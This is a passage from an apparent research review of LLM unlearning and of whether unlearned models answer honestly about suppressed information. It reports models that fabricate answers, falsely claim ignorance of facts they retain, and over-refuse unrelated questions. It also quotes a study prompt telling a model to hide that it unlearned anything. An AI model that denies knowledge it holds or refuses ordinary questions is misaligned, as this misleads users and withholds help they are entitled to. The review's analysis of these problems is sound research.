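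After unlearning, the models scored much lower on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular examples more than the concepts behind them. If so, unlearning can remove knowledge about allergies and still leave much of the dangerous topic intact. However, part of the gap may come from the test. The correct answer is C for 44% of the new questions, so a model that had lost the facts would still score 44% if it always chose C.

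Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, use a single fact to explain why unlearning damages others. Suppose a developer wants a model to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris". Training only has to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". This could happen if the model lost the link between France and Paris, but also if it lost the meaning of "capital" or no longer recognized that "is" should lead to an answer. Most of the activations involved are not specific to France, so training changes weights that the model also uses for many similar sentences.

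To measure this, Sondej and Yang calculated how unlearning the fact about Paris would change the weights of a small Llama model, and compared that change with the one for other facts. A similarity of 100% would mean that the two changes point in the same direction. The similarity was 84% for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and around 8% for more distant facts, such as that diamonds contain carbon.

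The same fact in other languages scored lower than the one about Madrid, at 54% in German, 48% in Spanish and 16% in Russian. By this measure, unlearning a fact does more harm to a different fact in similar words than to the same fact in another language, which is bad for both accuracy and suppression. The percentages describe the direction of the weight changes, so they do not mean that the model would get Madrid wrong 84% of the time.

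Sondej and Yang's remedy is to remove what many texts have in common before calculating each update. They find the main directions along which activations and gradients vary across the forget set, remove them, and update the weights using only what is left. The method reduced accuracy on hazardous questions in their tests, even when they stopped it as soon as the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, two older methods reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. A retain loss is supposed to prevent damage to other knowledge, but Sondej and Yang found that repairing a model this way takes more time and resources than avoiding the damage.

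### Whether shared structure causes the damage

The Paris example suggests that removing a fact can damage others that the model handles with the same internal structure. Comparing facts cannot settle this, because the facts about the capitals of France and Spain are also alike in wording, frequency and many other respects. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning algorithm, so they had similar difficulties.

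Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model instead. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, which they divided into biology (3.7% of the tokens), neighboring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and everything else. They reserved a few weights in each layer for biology. During one phase of training, biology articles changed only the reserved weights. The researchers switched those weights off for a random tenth of the other articles, to train the model to work without them. The remaining articles trained all the weights as usual.

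The special phase made up the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training, depending on the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* had introduced this technique to remove biology by deleting the reserved weights at the end. Wybitul and colleagues kept these weights and used the technique only to control how separately the models represented biology. To check that it worked, they compared the models' internal states on biology articles with those on other articles. By all three of their measures, the separation grew with the length of the special phase, most sharply between 40% and 60%.

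They then unlearned biology from all six models with three methods, none of which used any information about the special training. The methods were RMU, a form of gradient ascent that concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently, and a method that continues training on the retain set while moving the weights as far as possible from their original values. They compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With RMU and gradient ascent, the loss on unrelated subjects had risen about four times as much in the ordinary model as in the most separated models. With the third method, it had risen about 1.3 times as much, and the error bars overlapped.

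For the neighboring subjects, gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the ordinary model. The third method also damaged the ordinary model more, though the error bars overlapped, and RMU showed no clear pattern. No method's retain set included medicine or chemistry, so nothing in the training protected them.

This design supports a causal claim because the researchers set the degree of separation themselves. All six models trained on the same articles, and the same algorithms then removed the same biology while trying to preserve the same other subjects. The difference in damage must therefore come from something the special training changed in the model, not from the choice of facts or algorithm. Damage also generally decreased across the six levels as separation increased, which also supports the causal claim.

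Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than separation. Most obviously, it also concentrates biology in a small group of weights, which might itself make biology easier to remove. They also trained only one model at each level, so chance differences between training runs could explain a gap of 1.3 times, but are less likely to explain fourfold gaps with two quite different methods. The experiment measured prediction loss rather than answers to factual questions, and all the models were tiny. It is good evidence that shared structure is one cause of the damage, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect would be in a modern assistant.

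### Teaching the model false answers

Counterfactual training seems attractive because the developer decides what the model will say. Gradient ascent leaves the new answer to chance, and training on "I don't know" can make a model decline too much. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared all three approaches on RWKU, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their main measure was

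retain cost = drop in accuracy on unrelated questions ÷ drop in accuracy on questions about the target

With NPO, Llama's accuracy fell from 92% to 35% on the target and from 92% to 73% on unrelated questions. The retain cost, which is the second drop divided by the first, was 0.33. Training on counterfactual passages lowered accuracy to only 62% on the target but to 53% on unrelated questions. Its retain cost was 1.30, so the model lost more of what it was supposed to keep than of what it was supposed to forget.

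The table also gives each model's score on HaluEval, a benchmark of general user questions and ChatGPT answers that people had checked for hallucinations. Ye and colleagues use it to estimate how often a model avoids hallucinating on subjects unrelated to the target. The preference methods train the model to favor the new answer over its original one.

| Training method | Retain cost, Llama | Retain cost, Mistral | HaluEval, Llama (%) | HaluEval, Mistral (%) |
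|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 70.8 | 81.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 | 65.7 | 77.2 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 | 66.2 | 79.5 |
| Refusals or "I don't know" | 0.44 | 0.50 | 85.1 | 76.4 |
| Refusals, preference method | 0.54 | 0.58 | 91.8 | 71.5 |
| False passages | 1.30 | 1.60 | 38.2 | 70.6 |
| False passages, preference method | 0.92 | 0.91 | 44.9 | 33.5 |
| Several false answers per question, preference method | 0.61 | 0.71 | 45.4 | 56.6 |

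All three counterfactual methods lowered the HaluEval score in both models, usually by at least 25 points. Ye and colleagues call this hallucination spillover and explain it as a general habit of making things up, which a model learns when it is repeatedly trained to state falsehoods about one subject. The explanation is plausible, and the result is the clearest evidence in this area that suppression can make a model fabricate answers about subjects that nobody tried to suppress. The paper's formal definition of spillover is broader, though, and includes any departure from the correct answer to an unrelated question, even "I don't know."

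After refusal training, Llama's truthfulness score rose from 70.8% to as high as 91.8%. Ye and colleagues warn that this is probably a side effect of over-refusal, because a model that declines ordinary questions has fewer chances to hallucinate. A developer who looked only at this score could wrongly conclude that the assistant had become more honest, even though it had become less useful.

Mistral's score, by contrast, fell by 5.5 points after ordinary refusal training and by 10.4 after the preference version, almost as much as the 11.3 points it lost after training on false passages. Ye and colleagues say that refusal training generally doesn't increase hallucination, but their results support this only for Llama.

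They trace part of the high retain cost to contradictions in the invented material. Developers often generate each false passage separately, so the novelist Stephen King may be born in Beijing in one passage and in London in another. The model can't learn both, and training on them pushes its weights in conflicting directions. The gradients pointed partly against each other in nearly half of the pairs of false passages, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages.

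Ye and colleagues then wrote a consistent false biography for each person and discarded any generated passage that departed from it. In a separate run on Llama, this lowered accuracy on the target from 49% to 38%, while accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at about 57%. The model forgot more of the target, but the damage to its other knowledge did not shrink. Even when 90% of the passages were consistent, accuracy on the target was 51%, so a few contradictions were enough to cancel the benefit. Consistency also does not make the answers true. The experiment measured forgetting and general ability but did not test the model on HaluEval, so we don't know whether training on consistent false biographies would make it fabricate less elsewhere.

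The objectives Ye and colleagues describe have no retain loss, and adding one might reduce all of these harms. The ranking of methods is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

### Comparing the kinds of damage

The methods fail in different ways, and some failures mislead users more than others.

Gradient ascent did the least damage to retained facts in the RWKU comparison, yet gradient difference did some of the widest damage in RippleBench. The most likely reason is a difference in how strongly the methods were applied, since the loss has no built-in stopping point. When methods of this type go wrong, the result is often obvious. BalancedSubnet, which also uses gradient ascent, made OLMo complete "The opposite of up is" with "down" and then the word "measure" repeatedly. It also caused some odd declines on other tasks, such as a drop from 84% to 66% on judging whether sentences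 about sports were plausible.

RMU's damage is more local. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, it raised the loss on unrelated text by about a hundredth as much as the method that moves the weights away from their original values. RMU is therefore likely to look almost harmless on a general exam. A later section covers how a model treated this way answers questions about the removed topic.

Refusal training may not remove unrelated facts at all. Ye and colleagues found that refusal-trained models did worse on unrelated knowledge mainly in direct questions, the format used in training, rather than in fill-in-the-blank sentences. A model that can complete a sentence with a fact but answers "I don't know" when asked for it probably still has the fact and has learned to deny having it. This training can therefore make a model falsely claim ignorance about people who never asked for removal,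 although these answers would look like lost knowledge in an accuracy score. Ye and colleagues argue that false ignorance is also easier to fix than lost knowledge, because developers can fine-tune the model on ordinary questions until it answers them again.

Counterfactual training and the curvature edit cause errors that are harder to notice. A false birthplace for someone outside the forget set looks like any other answer, and so does a wrong total of 220 sheep at the end of correct reasoning. The curvature edit spares most common facts and preserves reading comprehension, so a developer could reduce the harm by giving the assistant sources to consult. Sources are less likely to help after counterfactual training, which rewards the model for contradicting facts it has learned.

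For Varnholt's request, the choice would depend on whether the company is more concerned about lost answers or false ones. That choice is hard to make from these experiments because none of them separates the wrong answers to unrelated questions into refusals, claims of ignorance, fabrications and nonsense.

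## What an honest answer about suppressed information would be

An evaluator who sorted a model's answers into refusals, claims of ignorance, fabrications and nonsense would still have to decide which are acceptable when the question is about Ilse Varnholt herself. Unlearning researchers have used two different standards, and the rules that AI companies publish for their assistants suggest a third. The standards differ on whether "I don't know" is a good answer from a model that does know, and under one of them, an invented birthday can count as better than an honest refusal.

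### Withholding, lying and misleading

Most philosophers start by defining a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the listener to believe. Someone who openly declines to answer withholds information without stating anything false. Sissela Bok argued in *Secrets* (1983) that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. For example, a doctor would have to justify inventing a diagnosis but not refusing to discuss a patient.

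Withholding information can still deceive people. In *Lying and Deception* (2010), Thomas Carson gave the example of a tax adviser who fails to mention an exemption the client could claim. The client expects to hear about it and takes silence to mean there is none. An assistant that answers almost every factual question creates a similar expectation. If it leaves Varnholt's birth date out of her biography without saying so, readers may conclude that no source gives one. Openly refusing to give the date avoids this because readers then know that something is missing.

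People can also deceive with true statements. In an old story, pursuers who did not recognize Saint Athanasius asked him where Athanasius was. He told them Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. An assistant could do the same if a user asked for Varnholt's birth date and it answered, "I have no access to the civil register." That would be true, but most users would conclude that the assistant doesn't have the date.

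The traditional defense of such answers is that speakers vouch only for what they say, and listeners draw the false conclusion themselves. Jennifer Saul argued in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is usually no better than lying. A user who wants to know whether the model has the date ends up with the same false belief either way.

### What must be true of a model for it to lie

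Applying these ideas to a language model assumes that it has something like beliefs. A functional equivalent of human belief is enough, such as stored information that the model gives consistently in different contexts when it has no incentive to say anything else. The MASK benchmark measured belief this way, by asking neutral questions.

That method fails after suppression. "When was Ilse Varnholt born?" is a neutral question, but developers trained the model to answer it with "I don't know". An evaluator who took this consistent answer at face value would conclude that the model has no belief about her birthday. Evaluators therefore need other evidence, such as whether the model completes a sentence about her with the right date.

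"I don't know" is also a claim about the model itself, so it can be a lie only if the model has some representation of what it knows. A person may sincerely say they have forgotten a phone number, then find they can still dial it from muscle memory. Unlearning could similarly leave Varnholt's date in the weights but cut it off from whatever the model uses to judge its own knowledge. In that case, "I don't know" would be false ignorance but not a lie.

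The output also has to be an assertion, meaning the model presents it as true in its own voice. Lines in a story the user requested don't count. The false articles that GPT-J wrote after private fine-tuning probably don't count either, because nobody had trained it to speak as an assistant.

Intention is the hardest condition to apply. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive from the definition of lying, because people sometimes tell lies that they know nobody will believe. If we keep it, the intention may belong to the developers instead of the model. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to make Llama 2 7B forget real people. One was just an instruction to answer "as if you never knew about them", which added, "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything."

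The model still had the facts, since one attack lowered its score for not revealing them from about 83 to 5 out of 100. So its usual reply, that it didn't know the person, was false in many cases, and a company that used this instruction would intend users to believe that reply. The model gave a false account of what it knew because someone told it to, though it is less clear whether the model itself lied.

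### Matching a retrained model

The oldest standard for unlearning is that the model should match the retrained reference model. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the ideal. If the match were exact, the model could reveal no more about Varnholt than a model that had never seen the article. This would also solve the honesty problem indirectly, since a model that no longer held the date could truthfully say that it didn't know. But evaluators can compare the two models only on a limited set of tests.

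The best-known test comes from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one model on all of them and then make it unlearn some of the authors. They fine-tune the reference model only on the remaining authors. For each question q about a removed author, they calculate a truth ratio:

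R = average of p(false answer | q)^(1/length) ÷ p(right answer, reworded | q)^(1/length)

The average covers several false answers similar in form to the right one. The exponent converts each answer's probability into an average per token, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Suppose a model gives the tokens of the right answer an average probability of 0.8 and those of the false answers 0.2. Then R is 0.25, which suggests that the model knows the answer. If both averages are 0.3, R is 1 and the model shows no preference for the right answer.

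The researchers then compare the two models' sets of truth ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of each model's ratios at or below every possible value of R and records the largest gap. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count a p-value above 0.05 as success.

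A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, which is more likely with fewer questions. If researchers remove 20 authors, with 20 questions each, a model fails with a gap of about 10 percentage points. With two authors, it can pass with a gap of about 30 points, and with one author, about 40. The test would therefore be among the easiest to pass when the request comes from a single person like Varnholt.

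Fabrications can pass because the test compares only the probabilities of prepared answers and never examines the text the model generates. An unlearned model that gives a made-up birthday also counts as a good match if the reference model does the same.

Liu and colleagues found this conflict in their own method, which builds on a 2023 technique for making a model forget the Harry Potter books. To make a model forget the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, they replace his name with a little-known one, so that "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" becomes "Paul Marston was born in". They record the original model's probabilities for the next token after the altered text, then train the model to give those probabilities for the sentence about Wattenbach. One version uses a single replacement name, and the other averages the probabilities over 20 names.

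Averaging over more names made the model fabricate less, because it flattened the probabilities until answers like "I don't know" became likely. In one example, the researchers asked about Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet. The single-name version called him a Swiss-Italian physician of the 18th and 19th centuries. The 20-name version apologized that it "couldn't find any information" about him. (Even that wording suggests a search that the model never made.)

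On TOFU, however, the single-name version was closer to the retrained model when Liu and colleagues removed 10% of the authors. The retrained model often strongly preferred some answers to others, while the 20-name version gave true and false answers similar probabilities. The version more prone to fabricate therefore had the higher forget quality. The researchers measured fabrication on real people and forget quality on invented authors, but the results still show that avoiding fabrication can conflict with matching the retrained model.

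Defenders of the retraining standard can reply that it was meant only to measure the influence of the data. TOFU fine-tuned its reference model on questions that all had definite answers, so little in that training encouraged the model to decline. If the model had first learned to admit ignorance about unfamiliar people, the same standard would favor "I don't know". This reply is reasonable, but it means matching a retrained model guarantees honesty only if the retrained model is honest.

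### Acknowledging ignorance

A different standard applies to the answer itself. One of Liu and colleagues' criteria for success is that the model should admit that it doesn't know instead of fabricating. A stricter version would require the model to give the same answer when users reword the question, ask in another language or use a nickname. Admitting ignorance protects users from invented facts and lets them know to look elsewhere, and it is also truthful if unlearning has worked.

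In practice, Liu and colleagues' scoring was much more lenient than their stated criterion. They used GPT-4 as a judge for three ratings that show the problem:

- For privacy, it gave the top rating to "I don't know", but also to false information and to claims that the person was fictional.
- For the quality of answers about people the model was supposed to forget, its instructions described both invented facts and denials that the person exists as appropriate.
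- For avoiding hallucination, it counted any answer indicating that the information was unavailable, including "XX is actually a fictional character". (The researchers had replaced the names with "XX".)

A model that called Varnholt a fictional character could therefore get the best possible result on all three ratings, including the one for avoiding hallucination. A model that invented a birthday would do as well on the first two but fail the third. The ratings can show that a model has stopped revealing facts, but a high score for avoiding hallucination doesn't show that its answers are true.

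Better scoring would not remove the main objection to the ignorance standard, that "I don't know" is false if unlearning has changed only the model's behavior. In that case, training the model to say it more consistently only makes the falsehood harder to detect.

A defender could answer that "know" normally means being able to bring something to mind. People truthfully say they don't know a name they would recognize, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store many facts they can't recall directly. If unlearning has left the date in the weights but the model can't retrieve it even after reasoning, "I don't know" is at least defensible. That defense fails if the model can still use the date to complete a sentence and has only learned not to give it when asked. The ignorance standard therefore needs a separate test of what the model can still retrieve.

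### Refusing openly without denying

The openness standard allows a model to withhold information but not to deny having it. The answer "I don't give out private people's birth dates" meets the standard, as does "I don't know" if that is true.

The main advantage of this standard is that an open refusal can be honest even when nobody knows whether unlearning worked. The refusal describes a policy, so it is true whether or not the date remains in the weights. Developers who can't verify removal can still make sure the model tells the truth about Varnholt. But the standard doesn't require them to remove anything, so it doesn't protect the date from someone who gets around the refusal.

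The table applies each standard to the question "When was Ilse Varnholt born?" It assumes that the unlearned model still contains the date and that the retrained model, which was never trained on it, usually gives a made-up one. The retraining standard compares many answers at once, so its column shows whether each reply would be typical of the retrained model.

| Reply | Retraining standard | Ignorance standard | Openness standard |
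|---|---|---|---|
| "4 March 1951." | Fails | Fails | Honest, but reveals the secret |
| "I don't give out private people's birth dates." | Fails | Fails, because it does not admit ignorance | Passes |
| "I don't know." | Fails | Passes | Fails as a false denial |
| "12 June 1948." | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| "There is no such person." | Fails | Fails, though a lenient judge may accept it | Fails |
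| "I have no access to the civil register." | Fails | Fails, because it only hints at ignorance | Passes only if the standard permits misleading |

No reply passes all three standards. If unlearning had removed the date, "I don't know" would also pass the openness standard. If developers had also taught the retrained model to admit ignorance, that reply would pass all three. Unless both conditions hold, an evaluator has to choose among the standards, and a high score on one may mean failure on another.

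### What a refusal gives away

The best objection to openness is that a refusal can reveal the suppressed information. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic's assistant that has unlearned the connection between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers similar questions about everyone else and refuses only about this patient, the user can infer the connection from the refusal.

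Probability theory shows how much a refusal gives away:

odds of a secret after a refusal = odds before × P(refusal if there is a secret) ÷ P(refusal if there is none)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients receives HIV treatment. The assistant always refuses to discuss these patients' treatment, and it refuses by mistake for 1% of the others. A refusal raises the probability that a patient is receiving HIV treatment from 0.1% to about 9%. If the assistant refused for everyone, a refusal would be equally likely whether or not the patient was receiving HIV treatment, so it would reveal nothing.

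An exact match with a retrained model would avoid this problem, because the assistant would treat the patient like any other stranger. This is probably the strongest reason to prefer the retraining standard when even the existence of a secret is sensitive. False claims of ignorance lack this advantage, since Au and colleagues showed that unlearned models' denials can reveal what developers removed. If a company trains a model to say "I don't know" only about protected people, its answers may be dishonest and still give the secret away.

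Governments have long dealt with the same problem by saying that they can "neither confirm nor deny" something. The US Central Intelligence Agency gave this reply in 1975 to a journalist who requested records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship used in a secret attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The reply is honest because it makes no claim about whether the records exist. But it protects a secret only if the agency also uses it when there is nothing to hide. If the agency said "no" whenever it had no records, then replying "neither confirm nor deny" would reveal that it had them.

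An assistant that used this reply consistently could no longer tell users that it had no information about a person, even when saying so would be true, harmless and useful. Varnholt herself could not learn from the assistant whether the company had honored her request. The reply also sounds evasive, so users may suspect that the assistant is hiding something when it is not.

Uniform refusal applies the same idea to a whole category. The assistant declines to give any private person's birth date, or to discuss any named patient's treatment, whether or not it has the information. Each refusal then reveals only that the question belongs to the category. But someone has to decide who counts as private, which is hard for people like a town councillor or a once-famous pianist. A wide category withholds information that nobody asked to protect, but narrowing it makes each refusal more revealing.

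The wording of the rule also affects whether the assistant's answers are true. When Liu and colleagues told Llama 2 to act as if it had never known certain people, it also began to refuse unrelated questions. Asked which reality show Donald Trump had hosted, it replied that it had no knowledge about specific individuals, including Trump. A rule phrased as "I don't have information about individuals" is false whenever the model does have some. Changing it to "I don't give out this kind of information, whether or not I have it" avoids this problem, because that statement is true as long as the assistant follows it.

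The objection is much weaker outside privacy and confidential business. Everyone knows that the Harry Potter novels exist, so refusing to recite a chapter reveals nothing. Refusing to explain how to make a biological weapon reveals only that the subject is dangerous, which the user already knew. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason for a model to claim ignorance of copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. For Varnholt's birthday, refusing all questions in the same category would be honest and would inconvenience users fairly little. The hardest cases are secrets whose existence is sensitive and whose category is too useful for the model to refuse entirely.

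### What the developers' rules say

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public rules for its models. Honesty and transparency are together one of the five values in the new version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. On a plain reading, a model would violate this value if it claimed not to know something it knows.

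The same rules require the model to withhold some information. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a user who mentions a pregnancy in one conversation and later, in another, asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message. Omitting it involves no false statement, and the colleagues have no reason to expect the information. Staying both silent and honest would be harder if a colleague asked ChatGPT directly whether the user was pregnant, since even a refusal might suggest the answer.

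Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one overall. Its description of the highest-level rules, which users and developers can't override, now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. The Spec therefore gives confidentiality considerable weight, but that doesn't make a false denial an acceptable way to protect it.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes declining from denying more directly. Claude may decline to share information, including a business's hidden instructions. It may also decline to say which AI model a product uses, but it should not deny being Claude. Claude should basically never lie, and this rule covers white lies and false impressions created with technically true statements. The reply about the civil register would break this rule if Claude gave it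 to hide the date. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. These rules come close to the strict form of the openness standard.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is weak evidence of how they do behave. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Unlearning may also have damaged a model's ability to tell what it knows, and without that ability a rule to be truthful about its knowledge doesn't help. Developers who train a model to say "I don't know" about Varnholt therefore have to check for themselves whether that answer is true, rather than rely on the model's honesty rules to correct it.

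## What unlearned models say when asked about removed knowledge

Most unlearning methods don't train a model to admit that it has lost a fact. In the experiments below, models usually made up an answer or wrote garbled text. Refusal training made them decline to answer more often but left much of the knowledge in place.

### A benchmark for honest unlearning

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Most of the results are for Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, and some are for Llama 3 8B. One method is refusal training. Three others, including RMU and a variant called BLUR, make the model's internal states or predictions on the topic random. The remaining five are gradient ascent, NPO and their variants.

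Gu and colleagues call an answer about removed knowledge dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the knowledge, fabricates a substitute, or declines at first but stops declining when asked again. Their measures cover both the removed knowledge and the knowledge the model should keep.

| Measure | How it works | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology (guessing scores 25%) | Has the model lost the knowledge? |
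| Refusal rate | Share of open questions that the model declines, with and without a reminder to decline if unsure | Does it admit its limits? |
| Refusal consistency | Share of those refusals that survive a follow-up question | Is the admission stable? |
| "I don't know" choices | Share of multiple-choice questions on which the model picks an added fifth option, "I don't know" | Does it admit its limits in this format too? |
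| Irrelevant choices | The same, with an unrelated sentence as the fifth option | Does the choice depend on what the option means? |
| Variation across formats | Standard deviation of the model's choices over seven prompt layouts | Does layout change the answer? |
| Repeated choices | Share of choices the model keeps when it sees them as someone else's answer | Does it stand by its choice? |
| General ability | A broad exam, instruction following and the number of correct answers to general questions | Did unlearning damage anything else? |
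| Agreement | Share of its own earlier answers that the model calls reasonable | Is it consistent about what it kept? |
| Resistance to misleading examples | Accuracy that remains when the right answer to every example in the prompt is "A" | Does it follow a false pattern? |

A program detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I don't know", "unable to answer" and "sorry". GPT-4.1-mini judged the same 4,000 answers and agreed with 87.6% of the program's flags, and the program caught 90.6% of the refusals GPT-4.1-mini identified. But the program counts open refusals and claims of ignorance together, so the refusal rate can't show how often a model gives each.

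For the follow-up, the researchers asked whether the model was "really sure" it didn't know and told it to reply only yes or no. They counted a refusal as consistent if the model said yes or refused again. The combined measure is

refusal rate after two rounds = first refusal rate × share of refusals maintained

After Gu and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr and then trained it to refuse, the model declined 63.41% of the questions in the first round. It maintained only about 41% of those refusals in the second round, so it declined 26.17% of all the questions both times.

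This large drop doesn't show that the model revealed anything, because the follow-up asked only for a yes or no. The model may have answered "no" because the question sounded doubtful. "No" could even be the honest reply, since the refusals used in training included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which is not a claim of ignorance. A model that has just given this refusal has no reason to confirm that it doesn't know the answer.

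### How each family of methods failed

Refusal training alone left most of the knowledge in place. Llama 3 8B scored 71.1% on the hazardous questions before training and 70.7% afterward, while its refusal rate on open questions rose from 5.9% to 15.0%. Gu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training masks knowledge instead of removing it.

The accuracy figures show that the model clearly still had the knowledge, but they don't prove that it declined questions it could answer. It got 29% of the multiple-choice questions wrong, so the 15% it declined could all have been questions it couldn't answer. Zephyr is more likely to have withheld answers it knew, because it declined fairly often while its accuracy stayed high. Comparing refusals and correct choices question by question would settle the matter. The training also cut Zephyr's instruction-following score from 99% to 26.6%.

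RMU had the opposite problem. It removed most of Zephyr's ability to answer the multiple-choice questions, yet the model declined to answer only 1.36% of the open questions, slightly fewer than before unlearning (1.85%). When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, the model invented a description. A user who didn't know the drug would have had no warning that the description was false. None of the measures counts fabrications directly, so it is unclear how many other answers were invented.

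Gradient ascent and NPO broke the model more visibly. When asked about Vioxx, the NPO model repeated meaningless tokens. Zephyr correctly answered 1,591 of the general-knowledge questions before unlearning and 53 after NPO. Its instruction-following score after NPO was zero.

On the multiple-choice test, however, these broken models chose "I don't know" most often. After NPO, Llama 3 8B chose it on 71.01% of the questions. The researchers then replaced the text of this fifth option with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California." The model still chose it 71.12% of the time, so the meaning of the option had made no difference.

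For another variant of NPO, both rates were 57.14%, or four sevenths. Since there were seven prompt layouts, the model probably picked the last option for every question in four of them and for no question in the other three. This pattern would also produce the reported standard deviation across layouts, 49.49%.

Gu and colleagues then placed the fifth option at random among the five positions, so guessing would select it 20% of the time. The NPO model chose "I don't know" on 19.24% of the questions and the irrelevant sentence on 17.65%. Refusal training did little better, at 22.36% and 19.61%. The original model chose "I don't know" less often, on 9.87% of the questions, but chose the irrelevant sentence on only 3.69%. It was therefore the most sensitive to the option's content, and unlearning seems to have weakened that sensitivity.

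### Training toward a refusal state

Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, tries to make RMU-treated models decline. It uses the same kind of loss as RMU but replaces the random direction with a direction r taken from the model's state when it is about to decline:

loss = average over tokens of ‖h(forget text) − c·r‖² + α × retain loss

As in RMU's loss, h is the internal state at one layer, and c and α are constants.

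To find r, the researchers wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith from Springfield has in his brain. They gave the model a long instruction to admit uncertainty and never invent details, recorded its internal state just before each answer, and averaged the 20 results. They then trained the RMU-treated model for up to 150 steps, which took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for ordinary refusal training. Layer 18 of 32 worked best.

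| Version of Zephyr | Refuses at first (%) | Refuses after two rounds (%) | Chooses "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85 | 1.53 | 3.30 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 | 8.79 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41 | 26.17 | 19.26 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 | 7.18 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31 | 63.00 | 9.20 |

With ReVa, the model refused about as often as it did with refusal training, and it maintained more of its refusals. It also correctly answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions, one more than the original model. But when the researchers kept asking in different words, its refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth.

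ReVa's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 30.56%, close to guessing. A model that could detect gaps in its knowledge should therefore have picked "I don't know" often, but ReVa did so on only 7.18% of the questions. A separate comparison of layers gives an even lower rate for layer 18, 3.18%, with 3.50% for the irrelevant sentence. The model had learned to decline open questions but did not carry this over to multiple choice, where declining only required choosing a letter.

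### Whether these models lie

Gu and colleagues, following earlier work on language models, define an honest model as one that recognizes what it doesn't know and consistently expresses what it does know. By that definition, an RMU-treated model that invents a description of Vioxx is dishonest. The MASK benchmark uses a narrower definition, under which a model is dishonest only if its statement contradicts what it has learned.

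Under the narrower definition, these fabrications are hard to call lies. If RMU removed the knowledge, the model has no correct description to contradict, so it is inaccurate and dangerously overconfident but not lying. If the correct description is still in the weights, the model might be contradicting it, but then RMU has not removed the knowledge. Gu and colleagues' case for dishonesty therefore weakens their case for successful forgetting. Low accuracy is consistent with both possibilities, so an evaluator needs other tests of whether the model still has the knowledge.

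A model that invents answers to fill gaps in its knowledge and a model that denies knowledge it still has both mislead the user, so "dishonest" is still somewhat useful as a warning about either. But they need different remedies. The first needs to learn when to decline to answer, and the second needs to stop denying what it knows.

The two-round refusal rate can also give false answers a high score. A model that retained every fact, always said "I don't know" and confirmed that answer when asked would score 100%. Gu and colleagues guard against this by also reporting accuracy, but this works only if the multiple-choice test detects the facts the model retains.

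It is also doubtful that ReVa gives a model self-knowledge. All 20 prompts used to find the direction r contained the same instruction to admit uncertainty, and the researchers averaged the model's internal states on these prompts without subtracting its states on answerable questions. So r could represent an instruction to decline as much as a recognition that the answer is missing.

When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa at layer 18 without RMU, accuracy stayed at 64.73% and the model declined only 2.43% of the questions. This could mean that the model declines only once the knowledge is gone, which would suggest self-knowledge, or that ReVa attaches a refusal to the unusual internal state that RMU creates for hazardous text. A better test would use questions about neighboring biology, some of which the model can still answer. A model with self-knowledge would decline the questions it gets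 wrong and answer the others.

### Four rewards with similar forgetting scores

Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward score determines which ones training reinforces. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, showed how much the resulting behavior depends on the reward. They used GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question (eight in their runs) and compares them with one another:

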